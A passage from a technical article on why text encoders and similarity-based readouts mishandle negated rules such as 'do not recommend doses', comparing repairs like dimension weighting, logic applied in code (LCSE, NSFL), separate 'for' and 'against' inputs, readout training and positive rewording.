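Suppose a rule has the embedding (3, 1, 1), its paraphrase (3, −1, 1) and its negation (3, 1, −1). The paraphrase and the negation both have a similarity of 0.82 to the rule. The values of vₖ are 0, −1 and 1, so with a = 1 the weights are in the ratio 1 : 0.37 : 2.72. After weighting, the paraphrase's similarity to the rule rises to 0.98 and the negation's falls to 0.11.

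Real embeddings have no separate dimension for polarity, so the gains are smaller. Weighting raised the eight general-purpose encoders' average from 77.3% to 81.9% on the paraphrase test with simple negations. On SemAntoNeg, 200 training examples raised the average from 59.2% to 73.7%, and 1,000 examples added little. But weights learned from simple negation raised SemAntoNeg scores by only 2.4 points, so the examples have to resemble the rules the system will receive.

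Weighting the embedding's dimensions lowered agreement with human similarity ratings by only about one point, and the unweighted embedding remains available for other tasks. However, a trained linear readout can already scale each dimension, so weighting mainly helps readouts that use similarity alone. Weighting also can't connect a "not" to the right concept if the embedding doesn't.

Kuan and Lee tried subtraction instead. They took the embedding e of a caption and removed part of the embedding of the negated sound:

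e* = e − λ e_neg

With λ = 0.2, this raised WAVE-7B's multiple-choice accuracy from 43.5% to 54.5% on AudioCaps and from 42.2% to 52.4% on Clotho. The other seven models changed by between −0.7 and +3.5 points. In retrieval, the share of queries with the right recording in the top five rose by an average of only 1.2 points on AudioCaps and 1.7 on Clotho.

The margins that Kuan and Lee measured for CLAP suggest one reason. If the name of the forbidden sound alone favors the recording with that sound by 0.072, as the affirmative queries did, subtraction overcomes the negated queries' margin of 0.018 only when λ is above 0.018 / 0.072 = 0.25. But a larger λ also removes more of the content that should stay, because e_neg contains more than the forbidden part. For example, subtracting "recommend doses" from the hospital's specification also removes some of "medicines", which the assistant is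 supposed to explain.

Subtraction requires a separate step that finds the negated concept. A system with that step can also keep the concept out of the main embedding.

### Moving the logic outside the encoder

*Similarity Is Not Logic* proposes such a method, called LCSE (logic-constrained score editing). The encoder only scores single concepts, and ordinary code applies "not", "and" and "or". For the query "umbrella and no person", the steps are:

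1. A language model parses the query into "umbrella: present" and "person: absent", joined by "and".
2. The encoder compares the picture with each concept. A formula turns each similarity s into a score between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(s − μ)))

For CLIP, μ is 0.22 and β is 30. A similarity of 0.28 to "umbrella" gives 0.86, and a similarity of 0.26 to "person" gives 0.77.

3. Code replaces p with 1 − p for anything that should be absent, so "no person" scores 0.23.
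4. For "and", code takes the harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower score. Here it is 0.36. If the similarity to "person" were only 0.18, the result would be 0.81. For "or", a different mean stays close to the higher score.
5. LCSE uses the result to raise or lower the encoder's similarity for the whole query. It lowers the first picture's similarity by about 0.07 and raises the second's by about 0.04.

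Keeping the original similarity preserves details that the parse leaves out, such as the style of a picture. A query without operators keeps its score, so recall on ordinary search was almost unchanged, at 55.2% compared with 55.3% for plain CLIP.

On NegBench's multiple-choice questions about COCO, LCSE raised the accuracy of SigLIP 2, a newer dual encoder, from 27.2%, near the 25% expected from guessing, to 65.2%. It raised CLIP's accuracy from 39.3% to 60.3%, slightly above the best retrained model. Scoring the concept alone and using 1 − p also ordered pictures correctly for "no X" 88.7% of the time, compared with at most 19.0% for the retrained models. The gain in NegBench retrieval was much smaller, from 48.0% to 50.8% with CLIP.

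Retraining and LCSE don't combine well. Averaged over the three FACTOR-Bench operators that exclude something, LCSE raised plain CLIP from 59.5% to 84.4%, but raised the retrained NegationCLIP only from 71.4% to 74.7%. A developer who plans to apply the logic in code should therefore test an ordinary encoder before a retrained one.

Vexler and colleagues developed a related method, NSFL, that works for text as well as pictures. It also uses the encoder's score for the two concepts together. For "A but not B", the score is

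S_A − g_B (S_AB − S_A)

where S_A is the similarity to A, S_AB is the similarity to "A and B", and g_B runs from 0 to 1 according to how well the item matches B compared with the other candidates. The part in parentheses measures how much adding B to the query helps the item. In the earlier examples from BLIP, the picture for which adding "man" raised the score from 0.35 to 0.44 gets as little as 0.26 for "dog but not man". The picture for which adding "giraffe" lowered the score from 0.35 to 0.27 gets at least 0.35 for "dog but not giraffe".

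NSFL raised pairwise accuracy on NevIR from 25.6% to 50.8% with the encoder BGE-Large, without training. On QUEST, the average ranking score rose from 0.065 to 0.079 on a scale from 0 to 1, with large relative gains for exclusions and smaller ones for "and". But taking the minimum or maximum of the separate similarities scored 0.056, worse than ignoring the logic and embedding the whole query.

That failure shows that separate scoring doesn't always help. It works only if the encoder scores single conditions reliably. CLIP is good at detecting visible objects, while QUEST's conditions are categories such as films set in a certain country. LCSE also depends on the encoder's reliability. With CLIP, it scored 90.4% when the encoder detected every concept in the question well and 76.0% when it detected at least one poorly.

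### A separate "against" input for the hospital

To apply this to the hospital's specification, a parser would send "explain medicines" to a "for" input and "recommend doses", without the "not", to an "against" input. The system would embed them separately and subtract the second result after the readout. In MANCELLE-3B, this amounts to reversing the control settings, which Castillo and colleagues found to be the most effective way to suppress a concept. Here are invented settings for three units:

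| Unit | For: explain medicines | Against: recommend doses | For − against | For − 2 × against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical information | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| Dosages | 0.5 | 0.9 | −0.4 | −1.3 |
| Football | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |

Simple subtraction gives the right signs for medicines and doses. Doubling the weight of the prohibition suppresses doses more strongly, but it also stops the assistant from explaining medicines and encourages it to discuss football. Football becomes positive because its negative setting only meant that it was unrelated to doses. A safer formula ignores the negative settings of the "against" input:

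setting = for − k × max(0, against)

The developer would still have to choose k by testing both behaviors. In a system that generates adapters, subtracting the adapter for "recommend doses" may not produce the opposite behavior, so the developer would need to run the same test.

Roles can also be given in separate fields, such as "who yields: assistant" and "who decides: doctor", so the encoder no longer has to extract them from word order. This requires new training because the readout has to learn what each field means. For "be brief and formal", adding two control signals brings back the averaging problem. The system could instead generate several replies, score each on both conditions and keep the one whose lower score is highest.

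Parsing is the first limit of this approach. Replacing perfect parses with GPT-4.1-mini's lowered LCSE's score on FACTOR-Bench by only 0.3 points, but the benchmark's captions mostly combine one or two objects. If the parser misses an operator, LCSE falls back on the encoder's own similarity scores, which may be higher for forbidden behavior than for permitted behavior when the specification is a prohibition. People should therefore check the parse of a specification before the system uses it, which is practical because specifications change far less often than search queries.

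Agreement between two parsers is not enough, because language models used as parsers could agree on a reading that the rule's author didn't intend. *Not What You Meant* (2026) tests language models on scenarios in which the answer depends on the formal meaning of "not". When the prompt didn't specify a meaning, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same answers to all 120 items.

An encoder can score a concrete concept, such as whether a reply mentions doses, more easily than a vague one, such as whether it is respectful. The negated score, 1 − p, is no more accurate than p. An "against" input can also suppress too much. Vexler and colleagues warn that excluding a concept may exclude a group of people whom the encoder associates with it, so a ban on discussing pregnancy might make an assistant worse at answering women's questions.

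Some conditions also interact. For example, the rule "Do not recommend doses unless the doctor has approved them" can't become a fixed "against" entry, because whether it applies depends on the conversation. Code would have to check for approval and switch the entry on or off. NSFL has operators only for a fixed set of patterns and none for nested rules.

### Training the readout on prohibitions

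If probes can detect the negation in the embedding but a trained readout doesn't use it, the easiest repair is to change the readout's training data. In the robot and image experiments described earlier, training on negated instructions or word-swapped captions produced large gains with the original network frozen. No published work has tested this recommendation on language models steered by an embedding.

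The training data should vary which behavior the "not" applies to, as the probe test does. Otherwise, the readout may learn to suppress every behavior whenever a "not" appears. The user requests also have to invite the forbidden behavior, as they do in the behavioral test. A developer can produce the example replies by giving a capable language model the same specification as an ordinary prompt, then removing replies that violate it.

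Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, found that models are more likely to ignore a "not" when they are confident of the answer to the original question. They designed a training loss that requires a larger change in the prediction in these cases, and it reduced errors with less damage to other abilities than standard fine-tuning. It may similarly help for a readout's loss to give more weight to requests for which the unsteered model is most likely to recommend a dose.

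### Giving the target model the text

Another option is to put the specification in the target model's prompt. Truong and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B scored 74.0% on NevIR without extra training when given the query and both passages as text, compared with 40.6% for their retrained encoder. But language models also make errors with negation, and recent work shows that they can detect a "not" and still answer incorrectly.

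In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave six open-weight models incomplete sentences such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". The negation moved the odds toward the correct answer in 95% to 98% of cases. But the models preferred the correct answer to the wrong one in only 45% to 58% of negated sentences, compared with 92% to 97% of sentences without a negation. As in many encoders, the shift was usually in the right direction but too small.

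The researchers traced part of the problem to attention in the later layers, which promotes words associated with the negated concept. When they blocked most of that attention, accuracy rose to between 64% and 69%. They chose the best layer for each model using the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, so these figures are somewhat optimistic.

How well models handle negation depends heavily on the task. In *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a claim follows from a set of statements, some of them negated. Qwen3-8B was right 98.9% of the time, even with two irrelevant statements in the prompt, whereas a Qwen3 model got only 55.7% of Zhou and colleagues' negated sentences right. Comparing two statements may be easier than producing an alternative to a likely answer. Results also vary among small models. Of the seven that Doan and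 colleagues tested, three scored above 85% on all the tests, but the other four scored below 60% when the claim and the statement described different events.

Yoon and colleagues tested more recent commercial models with pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" When a model had answered the first question correctly, adding "not" changed its answer in 48.0% of cases for GPT-5.6 Luna and 60.3% for Claude Sonnet 5. In the other cases, the model repeated the answer that the second question had ruled out.

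These striking numbers probably overstate the danger for an ordinary rule. People seldom ask what is not the capital of Spain, so a model may answer as if the user had made a mistake. "Do not recommend doses" is a normal instruction, and a model can follow it without finding an alternative fact. Neither model is among the strongest of late 2026. Still, the result shows that a developer can't assume that a model handles every negation correctly just because it is recent.

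Tests of models' decisions are closer to rules. *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (2026) asked models whether they agreed with statements about ethical dilemmas. Open-source models endorsed an action in 29% of cases when the statement said that someone should do it, but their answers amounted to endorsing it in 80% of cases when the statement said that someone should not. A more complex negation raised this to 97%. Commercial models had much lower rates. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) distinguishes this failure to register negation from the opposite fault, in which a model changes its position too readily when the wording changes. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) adds that a model can understand a negative instruction and still only partly comply with it.

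A strong target model that reads the text in its prompt will probably handle a direct prohibition better than a similarity readout does, and the prompt condition in the four-condition test measures this for the specific model. The main drawback is security. The hospital may have chosen a separate control channel so that patients can't override its rules, and putting the rules in the prompt would remove that protection. The hospital could instead keep the channel and use a language model only once, to turn the specification into "for" and "against" lists that people then check. Another compromise is an architecture like SHINE, in which the target model encodes the text in a separate pass.

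### Rewriting rules positively

The simplest repair is to reword the rule without negation. "Do not write long replies" can become "Be brief" with almost no loss of meaning. This requires no extra resources and suits a system with a few fixed rules.

"Do not recommend doses" is harder to convert. The obvious positive version is "Refer questions about doses to the doctor". Suppose a patient asks how many tablets to take, and the assistant answers, "Take two, and check with your doctor." This arguably follows the positive rule but breaks the original. The positive rule also doesn't cover a dose that the assistant mentions without being asked. A prohibition rules out a behavior in every reply, whereas its positive version usually describes only one acceptable alternative.

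The rewrite also keeps the word "doses", so an encoder that responds mainly to topics will still raise the unit for dosages. The hospital would do better to use the positive rule for what the assistant should do and to keep "recommend doses" as an "against" entry.

Changing the form of a negation is a smaller step that may help. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that language models' accuracy differed greatly depending on whether the same negation was written as a prefix or with "not". The better form may differ between encoders.

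### Matching the repair to the diagnosis

The diagnoses below come from the encoder probes and the four-condition test of behavior.

| Diagnosis | Repair to try first | If that fails or isn't possible |
|---|---|---|
| Probes fail on the pooled embedding but succeed on the token vectors | A readout that receives every token vector | Separate "for" and "against" inputs |
| Probes fail on the token vectors too | Separate inputs, if the rules are easy to parse | Retrain or replace the encoder, then refit the readout |
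| Probes succeed, but the readout uses bare similarity | Separate inputs with the operators in code | Weight the dimensions, or train a readout |
| Probes succeed, but a trained readout ignores the distinction | Train the readout on negated and compound specifications | Separate inputs |
| The system reacts to "not" whatever it applies to | Training examples that change only what is negated | Separate inputs |
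| The signal is correct but too weak | Increase the strength and check fluency | Change where the signal enters the model |
| A reference signal that avoids X has no effect | Change where the signal enters the model | Put the rule in the prompt |
| The model breaks the rule even as a prompt | Reword the rule, or train the target model | Use a different target model |

Separate inputs appear so often because they don't depend on how the encoder handles negation. They are the best starting point for a short specification made of clear topics. For long specifications with many exceptions, training the readout or giving the target model the text is more realistic, since nobody can reliably divide such rules into independent parts. Whichever repair the developer chooses, the system has to pass the tests again on rules and wordings not used in the repair.
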